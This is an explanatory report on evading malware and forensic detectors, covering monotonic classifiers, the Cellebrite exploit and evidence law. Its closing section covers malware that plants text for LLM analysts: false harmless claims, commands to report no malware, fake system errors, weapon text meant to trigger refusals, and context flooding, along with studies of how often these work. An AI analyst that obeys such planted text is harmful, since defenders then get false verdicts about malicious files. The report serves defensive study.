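Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out what the guarantee requires. Suppose an attacker changes program P into P′, and none of the available changes can lower any feature value. Every feature is then at least as high in P′ as in P, so a monotonic classifier gives P′ at least as high a score. If P was above the threshold, P′ is too.

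They also prove the converse, that anyone can rewrite a robust detector as a monotonic one by first transforming its features. But the transformed feature could simply be the robust detector's own score, so the proof doesn't help a developer find a robust detector.

EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, doesn't meet the requirement because it includes the proportions of different bytes in a file, and an attacker can lower one proportion by adding other bytes. To test the effect, Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one.

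| Detector and features | Detection (AUC) | Samples that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees, EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, 40 hand-picked features | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, 40 hand-picked features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Random forest, EMBER features that the attacks could not lower | 95.2% | 100% |

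With the full EMBER set, the monotonic model was worse on both measures. The last two detectors are not monotonic but did very well, so removing features that are easy to manipulate may matter as much as the type of model. However, experiments have shown their resistance only to the eight attacks tested, and a different attack could still work.

Herzog and colleagues reduced the drawbacks of monotonicity with MalSets, a detector for Android apps. It converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position, rather than adding the features together. An extra feature can raise these maximums but never lower them, and the final step gives them only non-negative weights. Only that final step has to be monotonic, so the earlier part can learn more complicated patterns.

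The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, though the effect on the features was calculated without rebuilding each app. Against all but one of the ordinary detectors, an attacker with full knowledge of the model got through with at least 95% of the malware that the detector had previously caught, but no attack got past a monotonic detector.

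MalSets achieved an F1 score of 38.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The same design without the monotonic restriction scored 48.1, so the restriction lowered the score by about a fifth. An earlier type of monotonic detector scored 23.9, compared with 38.1 for its non-monotonic version.

One drawback of a monotonic detector is that if a harmless app contains every feature of some malicious app, the detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. This problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used every feature, as MalSets does.

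Retraining makes the choice less clear. When attackers modified all the malware and the developers trained on some of the modified apps, the best ordinary detector scored 36.7 in one version of the test and 34.1 in another, while MalSets scored 38.4. That lead of about two to four points is smaller than the roughly ten points MalSets loses when nobody attacks. Its advantage is much larger against a new attack that the developers have not seen. It does not protect against an attacker who removes malicious features or tampers with the training data.

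### Scoring a file in pieces

Other certified defences divide a file into pieces, classify each piece separately and take a majority vote. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large enough majority guarantees that a limited change cannot alter the verdict. For example, if 70 of 100 pieces vote malicious and 30 harmless, an attacker who changes 19 pieces can only reduce the majority to 51 against 49.

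This kind of guarantee is less suited to the Cylance attack. If the attacker can add 41 pieces that are all classified as harmless, the vote becomes 71 to 70 in the attacker's favour. The Skylight Cyber researchers improved their results by adding the same text repeatedly, and a victim is unlikely to notice that a program has become larger. Gimenez and colleagues object to most certified defences because these defences assume a small change, while malware authors can make large changes as long as the program still works.

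A related method classifies many randomly altered versions of the input and takes the majority verdict. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, group a file's 2,381 features, erase a fifth of the groups at random and add noise to some of the rest. They do this 50 times for each file and use the size of the majority to calculate how much the features can change before the verdict might change. They report that this method held up better than an ordinary classifier against a tool that rewrites malware's instructions. Because this limit applies to features and attackers edit files, a defender must still work out how much a particular edit could change the features.

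Ponte and colleagues compared 30 Windows malware detectors, some of them certified, trained on the same data. They also tested the detectors on files collected five years later and on attacks ranging from a few changed bytes to megabytes of added content. Detectors using features designed by experts generally did best, while most deep networks did well only immediately after deployment. The certified detectors had a practical disadvantage, because setting them to a chosen false-alarm rate could interfere with their guarantee. The other detectors were set to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

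### Two forensic image classifiers

Forensic suites also use learned classifiers to sort pictures, and a wrong label can keep an examiner from opening the relevant file. Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024) tested two commercial products in *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*. Magnet AI, part of Magnet Axiom, labels pictures by subject and searches chats for sexual conversations and grooming. Excire Photo AI, which works with X-Ways Forensics, recognises objects and faces.

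The Magnet AI dataset had 200 pictures: 100 frames from pornographic videos with adult actors, 50 from animated versions and 50 photographs of clothes printed with naked bodies. It also had three chats written for the study, each more than 100 messages long, about sex, drugs and weapons, with pictures sent in them. The Excire dataset had another 200 pictures, including actors, deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of those actors, and people before and after facial surgery.

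Magnet AI identified most of the real nudity but missed some pictures that looked much like the ones it found. It found all the drug pictures in the chats but also labelled a picture of grapes as drugs. It flagged none of the chat messages, even the explicit ones. Missing the chat about sex is a serious failure, but the product's maker did not claim that it could detect conversations about drugs or weapons.

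Excire often returned the wrong people. A search for Brad Pitt among 20 pictures found three genuine photographs and two deepfakes. It sometimes recognised people after cosmetic surgery, but also returned others who did not resemble them. Sanna and colleagues concluded that examiners still had to check the labels themselves.

The study provides less evidence about deliberate attacks. Sanna and colleagues suggest that criminals could alter pictures so that a person would still recognise them and the software would not, but they did not test this. Their test shows that the products made mistakes on unusual pictures, and the samples were small. They cite stronger evidence of deliberate evasion from a 2018 study, in which Aditya and colleagues used specially altered images to get past Image Analyzer, a commercial forensic product that flagged offensive pictures. No later test of Magnet AI or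 Excire seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether their current versions make the same mistakes.

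## Cellebrite, 2021: forensic software attacked by the phone it examines

In April 2021, the team behind the messaging app Signal announced that a file stored on a phone could take control of the computer that police used to examine it. The file exploited programming mistakes in the examination software, made by the Israeli company Cellebrite, to run code of the attacker's choosing, which could let an attacker rewrite the report. By contrast, the text used against Cylance only changed a score, and the product kept running as its makers intended.

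### What phone-extraction software does

Cellebrite's two main programs run on Windows. UFED (Universal Forensic Extraction Device) copies data from a phone to the examiner's computer, and Physical Analyzer sorts the copy so the examiner can browse and search it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who has done some consulting work for Signal, writes in *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack* (2021) that more than 2,000 US law-enforcement agencies have tools from Cellebrite or its competitors.

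Signal's findings concern logical extraction, in which the software requests files from an unlocked phone. UFED mostly does this through the backup functions built into Android phones and iPhones. Logical extraction is quick but misses deleted and hidden files. Physical extraction goes deeper into the phone's storage and sometimes works on locked phones, but it is harder and less reliable.

Physical Analyzer then parses the copied files. Each app stores messages, pictures and contacts in its own way, so the software has to support many formats. In late 2020, Cellebrite announced that it could extract Signal data. The company had only added support for reading Signal's files from an unlocked phone, and anyone holding that phone could have opened the app and read the messages anyway.

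Parsers are a common source of security flaws because they have to handle files that somebody else wrote. For example, a file may list the next item's length as 100 bytes, so the parser sets aside that much memory. If the item is really 10,000 bytes long and the parser copies all of it, the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the excess bytes carefully may get the computer to run them as a program.

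Most software can reduce this risk by rejecting any file that looks wrong. A forensic parser can't do this as freely, because damaged or unusual files may be what the examiner is looking for. The phone's owner also chooses which apps to install, and each app determines what it stores, so the examiner cannot assume that any file is well formed.

### What Signal found

Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, published the findings on the company's blog in *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021). The post joked that the Cellebrite kit had fallen off a truck. Signal was not a neutral reviewer, since Cellebrite had just added support for Signal data.

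The Signal team found that both programs lacked standard protections that make it harder for an attacker to exploit a parsing mistake to run code. Cellebrite also shipped 2012 versions of components from FFmpeg, a free audio and video package, and had applied none of the more than one hundred security updates released since. moxie0 gave this as an example of poor maintenance and noted that the attack did not depend on it.

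The attack needed only a specially formatted file in the storage of any app on the phone. When the examiner scanned the phone, the file made the examiner's computer run the attacker's code. According to moxie0, that code could add or remove messages, photographs and contacts in the current report and in all earlier and later reports on the computer, "with no detectable timestamp changes or checksum failures". A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and here it serves the same purpose as a hash.

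The demonstration was much more modest. In a video, UFED reads the file and the examiner's computer displays a message that Signal's team wrote. Displaying a message is a standard, harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. The video does not show anyone altering a report. It also shows only UFED, although the post says that similar attacks exist for Physical Analyzer.

The claim about altered reports is still believable. Code running on the examiner's computer can normally edit the files the examiner can edit, and to change later reports it would only need to stay on the computer after the scan, as malware often does. The claim that nobody could detect the changes is less convincing. An attacker could replace both a report and its checksum if they were stored on the same computer, but could not alter a printed copy or one that prosecutors had already sent to the defence.

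The post ended with an apparent threat that future versions of Signal would occasionally download files that the app never used but that "look nice". Only a small share of established accounts would receive them, and the files would change over time. Pfefferkorn thought the threat was probably a bluff, because deliberately tampering with police computers or evidence would be illegal and could get Signal's own users into trouble. Nothing in the post shows that the files could harm Cellebrite's software.

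Even harmless files could help a defendant, who could suggest that the phone had contained a dangerous one. Breitinger and colleagues include discrediting a tool among the aims of anti-forensics because it may affect whether a court admits the tool's results. An attacker can discredit a tool without altering any evidence if a court believes that somebody might have altered it.

### Cellebrite's reply and the first challenge in court

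Signal offered to tell Cellebrite about the flaws if Cellebrite would do the same for phone makers and other companies whose flaws it used to extract data from their products. As far as Pfefferkorn knew, Cellebrite did not accept. Within days, it sent customers an update that limited which of its products could perform a logical extraction from an iPhone. Cellebrite did not confirm that the update concerned Signal's findings, but said it had found no real-world use of "this vulnerability" against its products. One customer told the news site Vice that the update seemed to reduce the opportunities for attack without fixing the flaw.

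The matter soon reached court in at least one case, in which a West Virginia jury had convicted the defendant after a trial that included Cellebrite evidence. The defence lawyer asked for a new trial and to examine the Cellebrite machine. Three weeks after Signal's post, Pfefferkorn said she expected motions like this to fail unless the defence had evidence that someone had corrupted the particular machine or extraction. She thought lawyers in cases still awaiting a verdict would have a better chance of getting access to the machine. No court had yet ruled on the question.

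An earlier ruling on a similar argument supports the prediction. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to Peterson's case. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, cites the ruling in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

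Courts have good reason for this requirement, since without it a single blog post could cast doubt on every case that used Cellebrite. But a defendant will find it hard to meet if the attack leaves no obvious trace and the police control the machine. Many defendants also cannot afford to have the machine examined. The companies that make such tools may resist scrutiny too. The maker of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures, fought to keep its source code from defence lawyers, though it lost at least once.

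A defendant who proved corruption might still lose, because an appeals court would ask whether the jury would probably have convicted without the unreliable evidence. Pfefferkorn notes that prosecutors often also have witnesses, cloud backups or phone company records. They can't get Signal messages from the company, which keeps only the date an account was created and the date it last connected, so the best independent copy may be on the other person's phone.

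### Phones that mislead the extraction

An attacker can also interfere with a logical extraction without taking over the examiner's computer. The software relies on the phone to supply its data, so someone who has modified the phone can change what the software receives. For instance, the phone could leave a conversation out of the backup or delete it when the backup begins.

GovWare's *Countering Forensics Software by Baiting Them* (2025), the summary of a talk at a security conference in Singapore, describes research on Android phones altered in this general way. The researchers tested forensic software after it had gained access to a phone and report that it offered little protection against hidden countermeasures that silently manipulated or destroyed data. They blame an assumption that extraction will proceed correctly once the examiner has access. The summary names no products and gives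 no success rates, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often an attack would succeed.

The examiner's software may have no flaw here. It can accurately copy everything the phone provides and still produce a false report, so updating the software would stop Signal's attack but not necessarily this one.

### Which checks would catch an altered report

Suppose a phone contains a message reading "meet at nine" and the final report omits it. Whether a check can catch the omission depends on where the message disappeared.

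A hash can reveal only changes made after it is computed. If the attacker's code deletes the message before UFED hashes the extraction, the hash will match the incomplete extraction. If the code deletes the message only from the report, the extraction's hash will still match because it does not cover the report. A hash of the finished report exposes later changes, but only if the examiner keeps it where code on the examining computer cannot reach it.

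Checking the phone with a second product can reveal more. Pfefferkorn suggests that if a defendant challenges a Cellebrite report, police can repeat the extraction with another company's product and compare the results. The second product needs to extract the data from the phone again, because if it only reads Cellebrite's copy, it will also miss any message missing from that copy.

| Where the message disappeared | Hash stored elsewhere | Second product reads the first extraction | Second product extracts from the phone again |
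|---|---|---|---|
| From a finished report | Catches it, if the hash covers the report | Catches it | Catches it |
| From a report while the software was writing it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| From the extraction, before hashing | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| From the phone's answer to the extraction software | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it, if it does not rely on the same answer |

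The table applies only if the second product works properly and runs on a clean computer. That product could read the same malicious file, which might attack both products if they contain the same outdated component. Agreement between two products is weaker evidence when they are likely to fail on the same files. Differences are not always suspicious, because a running phone keeps changing its files and the two products may support different apps. The hashes of two extractions will therefore rarely match, so examiners have to compare the contents.

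A simpler check is sometimes to compare the extraction with what someone saw on the phone. An officer who scrolled through the unlocked phone before the extraction may remember the message, though a photograph of the screen would be better evidence. This comparison also catches a phone that shows its messages normally but leaves them out of a backup. It is impractical for thousands of messages.

Products can also be tested before anyone uses them on a case. NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme sets out what a type of tool should do, runs products on test data with known contents, and publishes the differences between the expected and actual results. For a phone tool, the testers can put known messages and contacts on a phone and see which ones the tool recovers. This is a good way to find a product that regularly loses messages, but a product with the flaw that Signal found can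 still pass, because ordinary test messages would never trigger it. The results also apply only to the version tested.

Eight years before Signal's post, Wundram, Freiling and Moch argued in *Anti-forensics: The Next Step in Digital Forensics Tool Testing* (2013) that tests should include input designed to make the tool fail. One widely used technique is fuzzing, in which a program generates many malformed files and records which ones crash the tool. Fuzzing might well have found some of Cellebrite's flaws, given how easily Signal seems to have found them. A list of the product's components and their ages would have exposed the FFmpeg problem without any testing.

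Testing a forensic tool cannot establish that a particular report is genuine, and a tool that handles a million malformed files safely may fail on the next one. Examiners can limit the damage by analysing each phone in a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. Malicious code could still corrupt that phone's report, but it would have much more trouble reaching the reports on other phones.

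### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

If these checks fail or nobody performs them, a court may be the last chance to find the mistake. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires anyone who offers expert testimony to show that it probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The other side can also cross-examine the expert. But Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if a party presents a program's conclusion through a technician who ran the program without knowing how it works.

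UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the 2025 text of a rule meant to close this gap. If a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and that evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a human, the court would have to apply the standards of Rule 702. The rule would exempt basic scientific instruments.

Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 argue that parties should not be able to avoid scrutiny by replacing an expert with software. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule for this reason. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law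 professor Andrea Roth telling some critics, who feared the rule would encourage this practice, that "the status quo already allows this".

Other critics thought the rule was premature or badly worded. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would include a computer printout. Commenters disagreed about whether AI evidence should always require an expert. Some thought independent tests showing a low error rate might be enough, particularly if future systems could prove their own reliability.

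The committee responded by redrafting the rule in May 2026. Furman reports that the new draft covers only artificial intelligence and makes the party offering the evidence notify the other side in advance. It ordinarily requires an expert, but a court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional cases. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether independent evaluators have access to the system, what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

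These questions would help a defendant who suspected tampering, but the note is mainly about ordinary error and bias. It does not specifically address whether the person under investigation, or anyone else, could have manipulated what the system read. The new draft probably would not cover a basic Cellebrite report, because it defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a parser that copies out text messages does not obviously do any of these. Magnet AI's picture labels would fit that definition better.

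The committee chose not to publish even this draft for comment. The Standing Committee, which supervises it, took no action on proposed Rule 707 in June, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes this as a return for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to ask experts whether it needed a rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

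### The English presumption and the Post Office

Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on its output has to prove that it worked.

The law was once stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was admissible only if the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly, apart from any faults that did not affect the document. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and the present presumption replaced it in 2000.

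The best-known failure of this approach involved Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Horizon showed shortfalls at local branches that were caused partly or wholly by faults in the software. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who ran those branches, based on its figures. This happened without any attack on Horizon. The sub-postmasters needed evidence of a malfunction, but the Post Office and its supplier held most of the information about the software's faults.

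In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing the law. It proposed that the change cover evidence generated by software such as Horizon or an automated fraud detector, and exclude evidence that a device "merely captured or recorded", such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and mobile phone extraction reports.

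Treating a text message differently from an accounting program's calculation makes sense. Excluding the extraction report from the reform is harder to justify, because several layers of software copy, interpret and arrange the phone's data before a court sees it, and Signal's findings concerned that software. If the government kept its proposed boundary, the old presumption would still apply to a Cellebrite report after the reform that Horizon had prompted.

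The main argument against broad reform is practical. Computer evidence now appears in a great many prosecutions, including many driving cases, and the government worries that a revived section 69 could apply to every email and social media post. According to DIGIT, the government has also argued that the Post Office convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is true, but the presumption made those failures more damaging, because the defendants had to find the fault without the records that would have revealed it.

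Reformers disagree about what should replace the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was always questionable because the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong, and cites a fault in the courts' own computer system that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated because neither suits AI systems, whose answers are probabilistic. *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), from CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, expects that lawyers would soon settle on standard proof of a system's reliability and that the cost burden would shrink.

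Campaigners also tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported an amendment to set conditions for admitting computer evidence. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that, after a House of Lords debate, the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". On 10 March 2026, the Lords discussed following the matter up through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one speaker complained that this approach would leave the presumption in place. New rules could still help defendants if they required prosecutors to disclose known faults and provide the original extraction, which a defence expert could then run through another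 product.

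## Malware written to mislead AI analysts, 2025–2026

Since January 2025, some malware authors have added text to their programs for language models to read. The text does nothing when the program runs. It may state that the file is harmless, include an instruction to report nothing, imitate a fault in the analysis system, or raise a subject that the model refuses to discuss. Security companies have found such text in real attacks, including one on a target in Ukraine. There is much less evidence that it has worked against a product in use.

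### How a file reaches the model

If a suspicious file, which analysts call a sample, is a script, it is readable text and the analysis software can give all of it to a language model. A compiled program is usually too large for that, so the software first extracts features such as readable text and function names, much as Cylance's parser did. The software sends the script or the features to the model with the analyst's question, and the model returns a verdict, an explanation or both. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives VirusTotal's Code Insight and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender as examples of products that explain files this way.

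The malware's author controls much of the material that software extracts for analysis, which can include sentences the program never uses. Cylance's model only counted such text as a feature, but a language model also responds to its meaning. It may therefore follow instructions planted in the text, known as an indirect prompt injection, as if the analyst had written them.

### False claims and commands

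The earliest known sample is FRUITSHELL, from January 2025, a short script with variables named after fruit that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. A comment at the top, which the computer skips when it runs the script, is addressed to AI systems and describes the script as a harmless prime number generator. Cisco Talos researcher Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, points out that the script contains no code for generating prime numbers, so anyone who reads the rest of it can see that the description is false.

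It is unclear whom FRUITSHELL's author wanted to fool. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, people organisations hire to attack their own systems. Google's threat researchers reported that attackers were using it too. Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL was first uploaded to VirusTotal, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four unrelated actors. Some of these scripts were much more advanced than FRUITSHELL. The copying shows that other people thought the comment was worth adding, which takes almost no effort, but not that it had worked for anyone. No named product is known to have failed because of it.

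The second sample, uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal from the Netherlands in early June 2025, contained a passage ordering the model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case of malware that used prompt injection against AI detection, although FRUITSHELL is a few months older. Check Point gave the sample to its own AI analysis system, which identified it as malicious and reported the attempted prompt injection.

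This is the clearest result for any of the samples, and the attack failed. But the sample was unfinished. Parts of its code did not work, and it printed system information that malware would normally send to its operator. Check Point Research thought it looked like a test or a proof of concept.

### Fake system failures

macOS.Gaslight, which someone uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, is a much more capable program. It gives its operator remote control of a Mac and can steal browser data and saved passwords. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links it with high confidence to a group of North Korean-aligned operations.

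The program contains 38 fake system messages, totaling 3.5 kilobytes of text. Some are false reports of errors, such as an expired login, a lack of memory or disk space, or an operation that has failed repeatedly. Others are false warnings about security flaws. The author surrounded the messages with markers like those that analysis software uses to separate its instructions from the sample. A model that treated the markers as genuine might respond as if the sample had ended and its own system were breaking down.

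SentinelLABS believes that these messages are meant to make an AI agent stop early, shorten its analysis or refuse to continue. None of them contains a request for a "harmless" verdict. This approach may work better than the one in Check Point's sample, because a model that has learned to distrust commands in a file may still accept an error report. An agent also has good reason to respond to real error reports, since it can waste a lot of time repeating an operation that cannot succeed.

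SentinelLABS reports no test of the messages against a named product. It says the ordinary antivirus engines on VirusTotal still did not detect the program on 23 June, but these engines do not follow written messages, so their failure to detect it is not evidence that the messages worked. Apple's built-in protection already blocked that exact file.

### Text that triggers a refusal

Companies that sell language models try to stop the models from helping anyone build weapons. The model may refuse such a request, or a separate filter may block it. Forbidden material in a file can trigger either safeguard, even when the user only wants to know whether the file is malicious. A malware author can therefore add a request for weapons instructions to a file, hoping that the model will refuse to analyse it.

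In June 2026, the Hades campaign placed fake system instructions and text about weapons ahead of the malicious code in packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the security company StepSecurity also found an instruction telling the model to report the package as clean. The attackers evidently wanted the model either to refuse the analysis or to return a false verdict. In a related case mentioned by SentinelLABS, leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contained a special string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it.

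Some news coverage reported attempts to mislead AI scanners as successes. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, stated in the headline that the malware's fake prompts triggered safeguards and made scanners skip the malicious code. ESET and SentinelLABS describe the same prompts as an attempt to interfere with analysis, and there seems to be no public report of a named scanner failing on Hades.

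ESET found a simpler version in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. It also contained a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named this technique GuardBreaker.

GuardBreaker is good evidence of intent. The group used it in a real operation, and in other recent attacks the group's malware had checked whether the victim's computer was running well-known analysis tools. ESET concludes that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. But ESET does not report that the target had such a system, or that the comment stopped one.

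The method can trigger a refusal in at least some settings. For danq.me's *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* (2026), a blogger put partial instructions for making chemical and nuclear weapons into a draft post and asked a model to summarise it. A screenshot on danq.me shows Anthropic's Claude replying that its safeguards had flagged the message. This was one informal trial with a web page, so it is weak evidence of how a malware scanner would respond. The user could also see the refusal, and an organisation whose software detects refusals can act on them.

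### Flooding the context

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An attacker can try to fill this window with useless text so that the malicious code falls outside it. ESET describes a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, with a primary file that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. According to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, phishers similarly pad emails with dull text to get them past AI filters. The known accounts of the npm package describe its author's aim but do not name a scanner that missed it.

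There is better evidence that large files are a problem in general. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its own service with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, telling AI systems that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a test prompted by this discovery. The researchers added different numbers of these notices to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, then submitted them to seven unnamed models in a total of 18,400 requests.

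Up to 20 notices helped the attacker against some models, lowering the most vulnerable model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. A thousand or more often had the opposite effect, because several models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. One model's detection rate rose to 91%, and another's from 67% to 76%.

File size mattered far more. The models detected nearly all the scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes, with or without the notices. The models may have missed a few malicious lines among thousands of harmless ones, or they may never have received those lines. The largest context window in the test held 2.8 megabytes, so the researchers must have shortened every script larger than 3 megabytes before giving it to a model. In some cases, they may have cut out the malicious part.

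File size could also explain why Cloudflare found lower detection when notices made up less of a file. Average detection was 53.3% when they made up less than 1% of a file and 99% when they made up more than 25%, compared with 67.3% for files without notices. Cloudflare concluded that subtle notices are the most effective, but 20 notices make up a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models did badly on large files anyway. The drop from 90% to 67% is stronger evidence that the notices themselves can reduce detection.

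A scanner can guard against flooding by recording how much of each file the model received. If the model received only the first half, a result of "no threats found" applies only to that half, and the file still needs another check.

### The Talos study

Fetterman's study, published in October 2026, covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. They belong to four malware families that Cisco Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Fetterman describes the planted text as easy to add but inconsistent, and reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

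A 35% success rate is high for something that takes an attacker almost no effort, but it applies to the best techniques, so a typical piece of planted text presumably did worse. The rate is also per run, and there are two ways it could arise. The text might have a 35% chance of fooling any model on each run, in which case a defender could repeat the analysis, since three independent runs would all go wrong only about 4% of the time. Or it might fool about a third of the models every time and the rest never, in which case repeating the analysis with the same model would be useless. A defender would need to test the model and instructions that their product uses.

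### Why another test found almost no effect

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested a related attack eight months earlier and got a very different result. The models in that study looked for security flaws in code written for a legitimate purpose, rather than deciding whether a file was malware. Thornton wrote 100 short code samples, each with one known flaw, and added comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Eight models reviewed each sample with and without these comments.

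| Model | Flaws found without comments | Flaws found with false comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
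| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The last two columns, the most informative, show 48 new misses and 53 new finds across the eight models. If the comments were hiding flaws, there should be many more new misses than new finds. The totals are about what one would expect if the models' answers varied a little between runs. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The test was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a rise of ten percentage points in a model's miss rate, but a rise of five points could more easily have gone undetected. Some comments may also have worked on particular samples, since three models missed the same flaw after reading the same false comment. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments, with invented review records or references to real security standards, but they were no more effective. That part of the test used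 only 30 samples, which happened to be easier than the others.

Thornton tested a fairly weak attacker. The comments were the same for every model, and Thornton did not revise them after seeing which ones failed. The study also left out obvious commands like the one in Check Point's sample, because a human reviewer would notice them. None of the comments imitated a system failure or tried to trigger a refusal. The samples were typically 15 to 60 lines long, too short to test flooding.

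Repeated attempts can help an attacker mislead a detector. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), which is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Choi and colleagues, tested an AI attacker that wrote code with a real flaw and then read the detector's explanation of why the code was unsafe. The attacker added a comment disputing the explanation and tried again if the detector still found the flaw. It succeeded for more than 90% of 125 flaws on each of four detectors.

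The 90% figure is not comparable with Fetterman's 35%, because the attacker could make up to 60 attempts on each flaw and needed only one to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 60 would succeed about 95% of the time. But in practice an attacker with a private copy of the detector can keep trying, as the Skylight Cyber researchers did with Cylance's product. The detectors were also built on smaller or older models than the best in Thornton's study, which may have made them easier to fool.

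Choi and colleagues got a large effect with one attempt per file, so persistence cannot be the whole explanation. They added a false but coherent story to malicious programs, presenting each one as a legitimate security product. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 35 of the 50 original programs as malicious, but classified 30 of those 35 as harmless when the story was added. When the researchers used direct commands instead, none of the verdicts changed to harmless.

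Thornton's comments had made no overall difference to the same model, most likely because Thornton's models could check the claims. If a comment describes a database query as safe but the next line contains the unsafe query, the model can detect the contradiction. Choi and colleagues gave Gemini only information extracted from a compiled program, such as the functions the program used. Security products and spyware use many of the same functions, so the false story was consistent with all the information Gemini received. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker also chose claims that the detector could not check, such as the results of tests that nobody had run.

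By this reasoning, FRUITSHELL's claim about prime numbers is weak, because the full script is available to disprove it. Malware authors who learn from these studies will probably write more believable claims. Other models, though, were harder to fool in the test by Choi and colleagues. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 often kept their verdicts, but with less confidence and lower severity ratings. Lower ratings could still help an attacker if analysts handle the most severe alerts first.

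### Refusals and aborted runs

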